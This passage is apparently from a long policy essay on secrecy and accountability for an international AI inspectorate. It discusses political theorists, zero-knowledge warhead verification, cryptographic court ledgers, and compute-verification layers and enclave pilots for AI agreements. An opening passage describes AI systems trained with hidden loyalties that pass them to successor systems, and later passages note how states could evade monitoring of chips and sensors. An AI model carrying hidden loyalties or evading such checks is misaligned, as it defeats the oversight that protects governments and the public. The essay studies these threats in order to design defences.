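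The report describes three ways this might happen. Developers or officials could build AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. Someone could train hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone, and those systems might pass the loyalties on to later systems they help build. Or a few people could have exclusive use of systems that are much better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning. The last two depend heavily on concealment, because courts, rival parties and generals cannot prepare for an ability they don't know about. The report therefore recommends that developers share information about what their systems can do, and that more than a handful of people have access to the best ones.

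Davidson and colleagues see danger in an inspectorate's silence about the grid-hacking model, because the defence ministry then holds a weapon that the host country's own parliament does not know about. This reverses the usual argument for silence, which is that criminals might exploit the knowledge.

Others have argued for disclosure on related grounds. Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, warned in 2025 that companies might keep their most capable systems for internal use and gain power unnoticed. The same year, Anthropic proposed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their tests when they release a model, while letting them withhold trade secrets and information that endangers the public. This law would do little about the data centre in the example, because the ministry never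 intends to release its model. A duty to report has to begin when a developer discovers a dangerous ability, or at the latest when people inside the organisation start using the model.

A general danger rating would partly achieve this, especially if the inspectorate also published who owns the model and how many people may use it. Publishing even that much may spur competitors to catch up, but the risk seems worth taking for an ability that could help its owner overpower a government. For a narrower skill, delaying publication to allow repairs does little harm if someone outside the owner's chain of command already knows about it.

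Confidential briefings might achieve much of this. Coups fail when powerful people resist them, and a briefing could reach the opposition leader, the chief justice and the head of the army. But a president planning to stay in office illegally may decide who is briefed. Publication avoids that problem if the inspectorate can publish without the president's permission.

### Would publicity end inspection?

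Bentham anticipated the objection that foreigners would stop negotiating with a government that published everything. He answered that "just the same persons as treat with you at present" would still negotiate. At worst, he expected, diplomats would write more down and send home less gossip. He also thought Britain needed secrecy less than other countries because it was strong enough not to depend on surprise.

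The IAEA's history counts against this answer. Carnegie and Carson found that states gave the agency more intelligence after it improved its protection of secrets, and the German photographs of Yugoslav graves show the harm that can follow when a source becomes public. This evidence meets Bentham's demand for a specific harm. Under a strict rule of full publicity, an AI inspectorate would probably lose many of its tips and perhaps some of its members.

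Someone who believes that secret oversight is always undemocratic could say that no inspection is better than inspection nobody can check. That is hard to defend when the undeclared model can disable power grids. But the evidence from the IAEA concerns sources and raw intelligence. It does not show that states would leave if an inspectorate published its rules, its interpretations of them, or members' violations. The IAEA's Board already has to report violations to every member.

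### Disclosure that informs nobody

The philosopher Onora O'Neill makes a different complaint about transparency. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, she observed that public institutions had become much more open without a matching rise in public trust. Openness reduces secrecy, but deception is what damages trust, and an institution can publish a great deal and still deceive. Officials who know that everything will become public may also write blander, less candid documents.

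In later work O'Neill separates disclosure from communication. An organization discloses information by releasing it, whether or not anyone reads it. It communicates only if its intended audience can understand what it says and assess whether it is true. O'Neill wants people to trust those who deserve it and distrust those who don't, which requires evidence they can use.

Bentham would have agreed with more of this than his reputation suggests. According to *Vigilance and Confidence* (2017), trust and distrust go together in his theory. He wanted to design institutions as if officials could not be trusted, partly so that citizens would have reason to trust them. The villagers of Janawad met both of O'Neill's conditions, since they could follow a wage list and check it against their own memories.

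The amount an inspectorate publishes is a poor measure of its openness. It could be far more open in two pages than in a file of raw logs if it explained that a building had drawn enough power for a large training run, what the manager had said about it, why the inspectors disbelieved him, and how sure they were. Outside engineers could then test that reasoning, and reporters could question the minister about it.

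However, O'Neill's criticism does not justify publishing less. Most citizens cannot read a power curve, but some can, and they can explain it to the rest. Officials who withhold the data because the public would not understand it also withhold it from the people best able to show that the officials are wrong.

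## The case for secrecy that the public authorizes and cleared overseers check

Supporters of the middle position on secrecy accept a secret if the public has openly approved the rules for keeping secrets of that kind, and if somebody independent of the secret-keepers can check that they follow those rules. This position relies on officials being able to show material they cannot publish, such as a power curve, to a few people with security clearances who can find mistakes in it.

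In the data-centre case, the host country's parliament might pass a law that lets inspectors withhold informants' names, unpatched software flaws and the military purpose of a building. Citizens would never learn who sent the tip, but they would have agreed to this through their representatives. A panel of cleared judges could read the whole file. If they found a private bargain that let the ministry finish its training run, they would know the law did not allow anyone to hide it.

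### Thompson's dilemma

The political theorist Dennis Thompson defended this position in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Democracy requires citizens to evaluate what their government does, but with some policies and processes, "the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process" (Thompson, quoted in Chinen, *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, 2009).

Chinen gives the example of the code-breakers who were reading Japan's diplomatic messages before the attack on Pearl Harbor. If they had published what they learned, Japan would have changed its codes, leaving no more messages to evaluate. The argument for secrecy is often weaker when officials want to protect a process. According to Universiteit Leiden's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), the British government refused to disclose the minutes of Cabinet discussions about military action in Iraq because it considered secrecy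 necessary for effective Cabinet government. Publishing the minutes might have made future ministers more guarded, but it could not have thwarted a decision the government had already carried out.

Thompson offers two ways to soften the dilemma. One is to publish part of a secret now, or all of it later. An inspectorate could withhold the grid software's flaws only until engineers had repaired them, and open the rest of the file after twenty years. Bentham's complaint about secret wars applies here, because citizens could judge the inspectors only after the event. The delay matters little if governments can still reverse the decision, but a great deal if the inspectors have let a ministry finish training a dangerous model.

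The other way is to let officials keep the details of a policy secret only if they publicly made and justified the decision to do so. Drivers, for example, can debate and approve the use of unmarked police cars without knowing which cars the police will use.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought that secrecy could make an otherwise wrong action right, and that the people who understood this should keep the idea fairly secret, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005). Thompson's approach rules this out, because citizens cannot approve a practice if officials hide the reasons for it.

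Governments do not always meet Thompson's standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Declassification Reforms Are Classified* reports that a congressional committee put its changes to declassification rules in a classified annex. A committee staff member admitted that this was absurd. The annex may have named secret topics, but that would justify hiding their names, not the whole reform.

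Public approval of a general rule also doesn't justify everything officials do under it. Thompson and the theorist Amy Gutmann hold that people who impose decisions on their fellow citizens owe them reasons they can understand. Chinen describes their hard case, the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration defended the war partly with classified information that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and links to the terrorists who had attacked the United States. Neither claim proved true. Americans knew their intelligence agencies kept secrets, but this did not help them test the reasons for the war. An inspectorate could do similar damage if it accused a state of cheating based on a tip it would show to nobody.

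### Deep and shallow secrets

Gutmann and Thompson are especially wary of deep secrets, whose existence officials hide from citizens. When a secret is shallow, citizens know it exists and can at least demand to see it. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced these terms in 1988, and the legal scholar David Pozen developed them for government secrets in *Deep Secrecy* (2010).

Pozen's example is a set of photographs of detainee abuse. The photographs are a shallow secret if people know that an agency is withholding them, and a newspaper can then sue for them. They are a deep secret if nobody outside the agency suspects that it holds such evidence, in which case nobody will think to ask for it.

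Most secrets fall in between. Pozen measures a secret's depth by how many people know it exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. Suppose only the CIA's leaders and a few White House officials know of a plan to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If they tell several Justice Department lawyers, the group hardly grows, but the lawyers' main job is to enforce the law, so they may object or take the argument to other officials. An inspectorate could likewise make a secret much shallower by telling a handful of people who do not answer to its director.

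Pozen admits that a secret's depth depends on how one describes it. If everyone knows that the president is trying to defeat terrorists, no particular method comes as a complete surprise. A defence ministry could similarly claim that voters had approved its undeclared training run because they know that ministries do secret work. The law therefore has to name fairly specific kinds of secret, or officials can make it cover almost anything.

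Sometimes officials cannot even admit that a secret exists without giving it away. American agencies may then give a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that they have a document. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry defends such refusals if the public has discussed the acceptable grounds for them and procedures exist to check their use. An inspectorate might need this option, since confirming that it holds a tip about one building could expose the informant. Citizens cannot tell an honest refusal from a dishonest one, so they have to rely on the people who check the refusals.

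Overseers need to check shallow secrets too. The legal scholar Jenny-Brooke Condon points out that such secrets can conceal illegal conduct, and citizens who know that the photographs exist still cannot see what is in them.

### Tools for checking secrets

Each of the tools below serves at least one of Bovens's three steps of accountability: information, questioning and judgement.

| Tool | How it works | Steps it serves |
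|---|---|---|
| Committee with clearances | Legislators hear secret evidence behind closed doors | Information and questioning; judgement if the committee controls money or appointments |
| Closed court | Judges rule on secret requests, often after hearing only the government | All three, but mainly for the requests that officials bring |
| Inspector general | A watchdog inside the organization reads files and interviews staff | Information and questioning; others usually decide on penalties |
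| Fixed declassification date | Documents become public after a set number of years | Information, and late judgement |
| Public count | Officials publish how many secrets they created or searches they made | Information |
| Unclassified summary | Officials publish conclusions without sensitive details | Information, and some public questioning |

The US Congress generally trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves until the Senate and House set up their intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*.

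Public counts take little effort to produce and reveal little. They also let outsiders know that secrets exist, which makes deep secrets shallower. But they don't show whether the secrecy is justified. Pozen notes that US agencies reported 23,421,098 classification activities in the 2008 fiscal year, a record. Citizens can see from that number that officials keep many secrets, but somebody would have to read a sample of the documents to find out how many deserved protection.

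Declassification dates work best when documents become public automatically. The National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence officers, cites an estimate that 400 million pages are waiting for declassification review. An inspectorate that promised to review its files after twenty years could easily develop a backlog too.

### Sagar's objection

Overseers can use these tools only if the secret-keepers give them information. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political scientist Rahul Sagar argues that legislators and judges often lack the information to tell whether a disclosure would cause harm, so they tend to defer to officials who claim it would.

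A review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books retells one of Sagar's examples. In 1980 the activist Morton Halperin sued for the names and fees of private lawyers the CIA had hired. The agency replied that a trained analyst could work out the size and nature of a secret operation from a large legal bill. Judge Malcolm Wilkey ruled for the CIA, explaining that a court without expertise must give substantial weight to what the agency says.

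Congress has a similar problem because presidents claim executive privilege, a right to decide which secrets legislators may see. Sagar thinks the privilege is reasonable, since a careless legislator could get people killed. Heidi Kitrosser, in *Secrecy and Separated Powers* (2007), argues that the privilege must give way to rules on openness that Congress has made through a public process.

Sagar also considers letting a small group of legislators see everything, but expects the public to become suspicious of them because "their own conduct as overseers is shielded from public view". The Senate Intelligence Committee gave the public a reason for such suspicion in 2013. After a former staff member told a reporter how the committee oversees the intelligence agencies, the committee's spokesman called the information "committee sensitive" and unfit for publication, according to the Federation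 of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013).

An independent court or panel could settle disputes between the president and Congress, but Sagar (2013), in a web post about his own book, doubts it would work. The panel would have to know whether a president was hiding wrongdoing or only keeping a delicate negotiation from a talkative legislator. It would also have to weigh costs and benefits that nobody can measure objectively, so its decisions would depend on whether its members put public debate or security first. Political factions would be tempted to capture the panel, and citizens could not tell if they had succeeded. Sagar notes that Snowden's disclosures soon led people to question the secret court that had approved the National Security Agency's surveillance.

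Stephen Schulhofer has more confidence in judges, arguing in *Oversight of National Security Secrecy in the United States* (2013) that courts are good at obtaining expert advice and that security officials assess openness poorly because they are predisposed to dislike it.

How strongly Sagar's objection applies to an AI inspectorate depends on what is being kept secret. A panel of engineers needs no political insight to decide whether inspectors misread a power curve, but it would need a good deal to decide whether the board was right to keep quiet about the ministry. The panel could be captured in either case, particularly if governments appoint the people who review inspections of their own sites.

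### Why Sagar falls back on leaks

Sagar concludes that the public often has to rely on officials who disclose secrets without permission. These officials already have the information, so they do not need the president's cooperation. But voters did not choose the leakers or the journalists who publish their material, and Sagar calls it "a form of usurpation" when leakers and journalists decide which secrets the country keeps.

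Sagar therefore sets conditions for leaks. A disclosure must reveal wrongdoing, not just a policy the leaker dislikes, and the evidence must be clear and convincing. The disclosure must not place a disproportionate burden on national security. Officials should first try every channel inside the government, and they should identify themselves so that the public can judge whose interests the disclosure serves.

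An inspector who believed that the director had hidden the data-centre finding would therefore have to complain internally first. If that failed, the inspector could reveal the undeclared run but not the list of software flaws, and would have to be named as the source. Few people would take that risk. Sagar acknowledges that officials usually leak anonymously because they fear retaliation, and that this makes it hard for the public to recognize a partisan leak. Open, limited leaks of the kind the inspector could make are too rare to replace regular oversight, but a committee can learn from a single good one which file to demand.

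### Colaresi's reply

The political scientist Michael Colaresi is more optimistic about oversight. In *Democracy Declassified* (2014), he accepts that citizens cannot monitor information while officials are hiding it from a rival, but argues that legislative investigations, a free press and freedom-of-information laws that cover national security can reveal it later. Leaders who expect this have a reason to avoid corruption and incompetence now, and citizens have a reason to support policies whose details they cannot yet see. So overseers can be useful even if they are sometimes denied access, provided that the files survive and are eventually opened.

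Colaresi had already tested part of this idea in *A Boom with Review* (2012), using new data on oversight institutions in democracies and a statistical method that estimates competitors' strength from who beats whom. Democracies with effective oversight were more likely to win international disputes than those without it, and could expect to inflict more casualties on their enemies. Countries that combined competitive elections with institutions that later revealed classified information had the highest chances of success.

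This is useful evidence against the claim that oversight weakens a country, but much weaker evidence that oversight prevents abuse, because a government can win a war and still hide its crimes. The reason for the success is also uncertain. Bell and Machain (2018) note in *Democracy, Transparency, and Secrecy in Crisis* that Colaresi's results do not show that democracies with strong delayed oversight keep more secrets, as the theory implies they should. Helga Hernes, a former head of Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, observes in a review of Colaresi's book that such committees mostly monitor a state's spying on its own citizens and rarely deal with foreign policy. Press freedom, or some other advantage of these countries, might therefore explain more of their success than the committees do.

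### What evidence would decide

Sagar and Colaresi could both be right. Sagar doubts that overseers can uncover an abuse that a president has decided to conceal, while Colaresi expects the prospect of later exposure to make abuses rarer. Researchers could test Sagar's claim by checking who first discovered known abuses and what officials had told the overseers. If leakers and journalists nearly always discovered the abuses first, Sagar would have a strong case. But this test would miss unexposed abuses, and a record without scandals could mean either that officials behaved well or that they concealed their abuses.

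Historians could run a fairer test by taking a random sample of secret files once they are opened and comparing what officials did with what they told their overseers at the time. If Colaresi is right, abuses should be rarer where officials knew the files would open on a fixed date.

Comparisons between countries would also help, especially if they looked at what overseers have the power to do. *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* (The Strategy Bridge, 2023) describes a study whose researchers expected military oversight to differ between presidential and parliamentary systems, but found large differences within each type instead. These differences depended on the number and focus of the oversight bodies and how far the executive controlled them. This suggests that research on secrecy should compare overseers who can demand a file with those who can only request it.

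Leaks are harder to assess. Pozen argues that the US government deliberately tolerates many of them. In a reply in the Harvard Law Review's online forum, Sagar (2013) doubted that anyone could evaluate the overall consequences, because there are too many confounding variables. That also makes it hard to know whether the disciplined leaks Sagar would accept do more good than harm.

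## The case for proving compliance without revealing secrets

Judges and legislators with security clearances can check an inspectorate only by seeing its secrets, and each extra person who sees a secret could leak or misuse it. Some computer scientists and arms-control researchers therefore want fewer people to see secrets. Under their approach, a data centre's operator would prove to inspectors that no undeclared training run had taken place there, without revealing anything else. A defence ministry could then let a rival power check its data centre, and a member of parliament could read the result without a clearance.

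### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gave this aim its name and a vocabulary. The designers of such a system decide who should learn what, when, and what they may do with it, then enforce the decision with technology and law. The idea is much older than computers. In a secret ballot, the public learns how many votes each candidate got but not who cast them. A sniffer dog can clear a suitcase without anyone opening it.

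Most checks reveal more than they need to. A doorman who wants to know whether a customer is old enough to enter also sees the name and address on the driving licence. The customer could cut out the date of birth and show only that, but nobody would trust it. If the licence is photocopied, the customer cannot control what happens to the copy. A trusted third party can inspect sensitive material on everyone's behalf, but then somebody has to oversee the third party, a difficulty that Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem.

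They divide the task into five parts:

- Input privacy lets people process information without seeing it, as a postal worker delivers a sealed letter.
- Output privacy prevents the recipient of a result from working backwards to the information behind it. If a firm of ten announces an average salary of £40,000, and announces £41,000 after one person joins, anybody can calculate that the newcomer earns £51,000. Adding a little random noise to the published averages would prevent this.
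- Input verification shows that the information came from the right source, like the signature on a letter.
- Output verification shows that somebody processed the information correctly. A tax auditor does this by comparing a company's accounts with the tax rules.
- Flow governance settles who can change the arrangement. A safe-deposit box with two keys, held by different people, stops either of them from opening it alone.

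In the data-centre case, a computer could analyse the network logs without the inspectors reading them (input privacy) and report only whether it found an undeclared run, without revealing anything about the ministry's other work (output privacy). The inspectors would need to know that the logs came from those chips (input verification) and that the computer ran the agreed analysis (output verification). Neither the ministry nor the inspectorate should be able to alter the analysis on its own (flow governance).

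Privacy and verification usually conflict, because an auditor who cannot read the accounts has little reason to believe them. Cryptography can ease this conflict by letting an auditor run agreed tests on data that stay hidden. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) stresses that small organizations could then audit information they cannot access. That would help small states that join an AI agreement but have no spies of their own and little chance of seeing a superpower's files.

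### The warhead protocol

Nuclear disarmament is an extreme case of this problem. If a treaty requires a state to dismantle warheads, inspectors must confirm that the warheads are real without learning how to build one. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) calls this a paradox. Earlier proposals relied on an information barrier, an electronic instrument that measures the warhead but shows only whether it passed. Either side might have tampered with the instrument. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) adds that such barriers make the equipment more complicated and harder to certify.

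They replaced the barrier with a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Computer scientists invented these proofs in the 1980s for digital data, and Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe how the team adapted them to physical objects from 2012 onwards. A sound procedure will convince the checker of a true statement and should almost never convince them of a false one, and repeating it makes a mistake less likely.

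The inspectors start with a reference warhead that they have good reason to think is real, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. They test whether another item matches it. The host fires neutrons through each item into an array of bubble detectors, which contain tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The detectors have no electronics to hack. Counting the bubbles behind a warhead would reveal its design, because fewer neutrons get through its denser parts. So the host privately adds bubbles to the detectors beforehand to cancel out the pattern.

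Suppose each of three detectors would record 100 bubbles if nothing blocked the beam. A genuine warhead lets 30, 50 and 80 neutrons through to them. The host secretly preloads the detectors with 70, 50 and 20 bubbles, so every total comes to 100. The inspectors see the same numbers that an unblocked beam would produce in detectors that weren't preloaded, so they learn nothing about the warhead's shape.

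Suppose the host wants to pass off a fake with no plutonium core, which lets through 60, 50 and 80 neutrons. Correctly preloaded detectors would show 130 in the first position, so the host prepares a rigged set with a preload of 40 there instead of 70.

| Detectors | Item | Preload plus neutrons | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest set | Genuine warhead | 70+30, 50+50, 20+80 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Honest set | Fake | 70+60, 50+50, 20+80 | 130, 100, 100 |
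| Rigged set | Fake | 40+60, 50+50, 20+80 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Rigged set | Genuine warhead | 40+30, 50+50, 20+80 | 70, 100, 100 |

The host must bring two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind which item. A host who rigs one set to make a fake item pass succeeds only if that set ends up behind the fake, which happens half the time. Otherwise both items give the wrong totals. The chance of cheating undetected halves with each round, to about 3 per cent after five. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

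Neutron counts vary at random, and this variation could reveal the secret. If the host preloaded exact numbers, all the variation in a total would come from neutrons that had passed through the warhead, and inspectors could estimate how many there were. The host therefore varies the preloads at random too, so the totals scatter just as they would if the stand were empty. Detectors also need to record far more than 100 neutrons, because chance alone could easily move a count of 100 by ten. The simulations Glaser and Goldston presented used a maximum of 5,000, which typically varies by about 70, or 1.4 per cent. Calculations in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* show that the method can reliably detect missing material at such counts while revealing nothing about a genuine item.

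Two years later, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues reported a physical test in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They used different arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. Their system could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. The test showed that the method works on simple objects, but it did not involve a real weapon or a government trying to cheat.

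The protocol also has limits that experiments cannot remove. It shows only that two items match, so if the reference warhead is a fake, matching fakes will pass too. The zero-knowledge guarantee holds only if the host prepares the detectors correctly. An honest host who preloads the wrong number by mistake will produce a total of, say, 110, which reveals a little about the design and looks like cheating.

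Politics has held the method back more than physics has. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a 2015 American Physical Society newsletter article, reports that the method had advanced little since the 2014 paper and had little need to. One person interviewed for the article suggested that states develop simple inspection equipment together, so that everyone knows what it is supposed to be when it arrives. Joint development would also suit AI inspection, because rivals are more likely to trust a device they both helped design.

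### Sealed court orders on a public ledger

The warhead protocol lets a state prove something to inspectors, but citizens need inspectors to be able to prove things to the public. A proposal for American courts comes closer to that. Judges approve electronic surveillance in sealed cases and often forbid technology companies from telling the people under surveillance. The secrecy keeps suspects from sabotaging an investigation, but it also prevents the public from knowing whether officials abuse the power. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, build on a judge's suggestion that courts publish a paper cover sheet with a few facts about each case, and develop a cryptographic alternative.

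Under their proposal, judges, law enforcement agencies and companies would each publish cryptographic commitments to what they did. A commitment is a short code calculated from a document and a long random number. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but changing a single word would produce a different code. The participants post these codes on a ledger that anyone can read and nobody can quietly erase. When a court eventually unseals an order, anyone can recalculate the code and check that the order matches the judge's original commitment. Until then, outsiders can count the codes, which makes deep secrets shallower in Pozen's terms.

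Officials could also attach zero-knowledge proofs. A company could prove, for example, that it handed over data only from accounts the judge had listed, without naming the accounts. Courts could choose how specific these statements should be.

For statistics, Frankle and colleagues use multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result together although none of them sees the others' data. Suppose that three judges approved 12, 5 and 8 orders and want to publish only the total. Each splits the number into three random-looking parts that add up to it and sends one part to each of three computers:

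| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Judge's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 40 | −35 | 7 | 12 |
| Judge B | −10 | 22 | −7 | 5 |
| Judge C | 3 | −15 | 20 | 8 |
| Sum | 33 | −28 | 20 | 25 |

Each computer publishes its sum, and the three sums add up to 25. No computer receives enough information to work out any judge's number. Frankle and colleagues organized their version to follow the hierarchy of the courts and found that it ran efficiently at the scale of the whole federal judiciary.

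The ledger covers only what people enter in it. An agent who gets someone's messages without asking a judge will leave no code. But agencies and companies must commit separately, so both would have to hide the request. A commitment also cannot show that a document was honest, so if an agent lied to obtain an order, the ledger will simply preserve the lie.

An AI inspectorate could adopt commitments now with ordinary software. It could commit to every tip, inspection report and refused visit, and publish the codes in monthly batches so that their timing revealed nothing. If the director later removed the data-centre report or softened its conclusion, a cleared panel could compare the file with the published code and detect the change. The codes would also help historians check whether officials had told their overseers the truth, by showing that the files were the originals.

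### Checking AI without reading the code

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Inspectors would have to check that the operator did the computing it declared, that this computing followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there were no hidden chips. The paper describes six largely independent ways to do all this, called layers.

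| Layer | How it works | What protects the operator's secrets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they computed | Tests run on encrypted data inside the chip | Hackers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Jointly secured computers analyse the samples and release a verdict | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
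| Outside sensors and re-running | Power meters estimate total computing, and inspectors repeat samples of declared work | The same jointly secured computers | Small violations disappear in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Limits on what staff may report | A violation may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | An agreed list of topics | Staff may lie convincingly |
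| National intelligence | States spy on each other | Nothing the operator controls | Other states cannot easily check the claims |

The three technical layers come closest to structured transparency because they let inspectors check models, data and code without seeing them. They depend on either Confidential Computing or a "trusted cluster". Confidential Computing is a chip feature that lets parties pool encrypted data for use only by a program they have all approved. A trusted cluster is a small group of computers in a room that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and secure the computers, and the inspected state controls what leaves the room. If only "pass" or "fail" can leave, an inspector has very little opportunity to steal a model.

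The manager's story about hardware tests could be checked with simple arithmetic. Suppose the building has 10,000 chips, which could run for 11.8 million chip-hours over seven weeks (1,176 hours). Power meters suggest that they were busy for 10 million of these. The operator declares 4 million chip-hours of work for customers, and inspectors re-run random samples of it in the trusted cluster and get matching results. As in the warhead protocol, the operator cannot know beforehand which samples the inspectors will pick. The other 6 million chip-hours are unexplained, equivalent to about 5,000 chips running the whole time. But a 5 per cent error in the meters' estimate could hide 500,000 chip-hours, or about 425 chips running for seven weeks.

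Baker and colleagues expect skilled states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers solve many remaining problems. The features built into chips are the biggest worry. Intel reported that researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's relevant security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws after production, and replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A state might also distrust chips designed by its rival. Separate devices avoid some of these difficulties because engineers can design them for security rather than speed, but using them could mean making and installing millions.

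Whistleblower programmes and interviews are available much sooner. They also protect the technical layers, since a state that wanted to tamper with chips or sensors would need staff to do it, and any of them might talk.

### Physical access as a substitute

An agreement might be needed before the technology to verify it is ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments could often make up for missing technology by letting inspectors see more. Chips that could securely report their own location were at least two years away when the paper was written, but inspectors could visit a data centre, compare serial numbers with a register and install cameras to check that nobody moved the chips.

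Inspectors could also restrict the training of large models, without reading any code, by limiting how chips are connected. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a much smaller group can answer customers' questions. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside, and use cameras to check that nobody rewired them. The restriction might also block legitimate services that handle images or video, and it could fail if developers learned to train models across slow connections.

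Another method uses a short period of wide access to reduce later intrusion. While a data centre does permitted work, an inspector reads the code and records the power use. Afterwards, the inspectorate monitors only the power readings and asks to see the code again if they change. In an emergency, an operator could prove that no training is happening by switching off the power, but this would also stop everything else.

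Each of these substitutes gives up some of the secrecy that made the approach attractive. An inspector who reads the code can remember it. Scher and Thiergart suggest using people from neutral countries, or inspectors who live on site and have little contact with home, but somebody still has to trust and oversee them. Bandwidth limits and serial numbers reveal far less than code, so inspectors should try those first.

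The research may also become outdated quickly. Scher and Thiergart estimated that most of their methods needed years of work, and warned that methods designed against today's attackers would probably not withstand superintelligent AI.

### What the enclave pilots proved

Several organizations have already tried Confidential Computing in small tests. It uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The enclave also produces an attestation, a signed record of the software it is running. After both parties check this record, a developer can submit a model and a tester can submit test questions. Both receive the agreed results without seeing each other's material.

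In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology data set in place of the institute's secret questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing. People spent the rest of the time checking and approving the code, even though everyone was on the same call. The trial showed that two organizations could follow the procedure, but neither had a real secret at stake, and the researcher could see the model's design.

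In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that outsiders had tested a proprietary Gemini model on confidential questions without either side seeing the other's secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used unreleased questions from the industry consortium MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute separately used its own questions about harmful content in the local context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* calls this the milestone that the 2024 trial had missed, because both sides now had real secrets to protect.

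The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious than the announcement. It explains that the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran partly on proprietary Google code that the testers could not fully inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild all the enclave's software from its source code and check that the result matched. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

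Enclaves are supposed to protect users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. In this pilot, Google was the cloud company, the owner of the model, and the party that should not see the questions. The arrangement was reasonable for this purpose because Google had little reason to risk its reputation over a set of test questions, but two hostile states would need much stronger guarantees. The pilot also ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The largest models need many chips, and communication between them creates new ways for information to leak.

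The report gives no scores for the model, but it shows that a company and outside testers can each keep a real secret during a test. The same technology could also help the public check official decisions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes enclaves for governments that use AI to assess grant applications, and notes that Microsoft already sells a service with a publicly verifiable record of which model and instructions it has approved.

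### What a proof cannot settle

In the data-centre case, a proof limited to the agreed question would have revealed the undeclared run but missed the model's skill with grid software, unless somebody had thought to add a hacking test. Baker and colleagues therefore consider letting human auditors design new tests as they go, but the auditors would learn more about the secret from every intermediate result. AI auditors could do the same work, and their operators could erase their memories afterwards. Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this. Agents have since become much more capable, but two rival states would still have to agree on one that both trusted.

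A one-word answer is also little help with repairs. Grid companies cannot fix their software if they learn only that a model "failed" a hacking test, so somebody has to see the flaws. Structured transparency can protect military and commercial secrets much better than it can deal with hazardous findings.

Even a perfect proof that an operator followed a rule does not show that the rule is a good one. For example, Baker and colleagues note that a limit on the computing power used to train a model may not achieve the aim of preventing harmful abilities. Scher and Thiergart expect such limits to become less reliable as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. Trask and colleagues describe a different kind of bad rule in a 2020 paper, warning that a company could analyse people's online activity in perfect privacy and use the results to manipulate them. They advise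 asking for whom an arrangement is "ideal".

Secret rules make this problem worse. Before the work on court orders, Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposed a cryptographic scheme for reconciling secret law with public accountability, and showed that it could run on a public blockchain. Such a scheme might deter officials from quietly changing a secret rule or applying it unevenly. But in the phone-records case the secret interpretation was mistaken, so proof that every official had followed it would not have prevented the failure.

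Most citizens could not check the proofs themselves and would have to rely on engineers, chip makers and cryptographers. But if the software is public and anyone can rebuild it exactly, any expert who gets a different result can expose a fraud by publishing it, as Trask and colleagues point out in the 2026 report. The public then needs only one of many experts to be honest, whereas it has to trust the members of a secret committee. This argument does not hold at the lowest levels of the system, where Intel and AMD keep their code secret. It also did not apply to the Gemini pilot, because outsiders could not reproduce the software.

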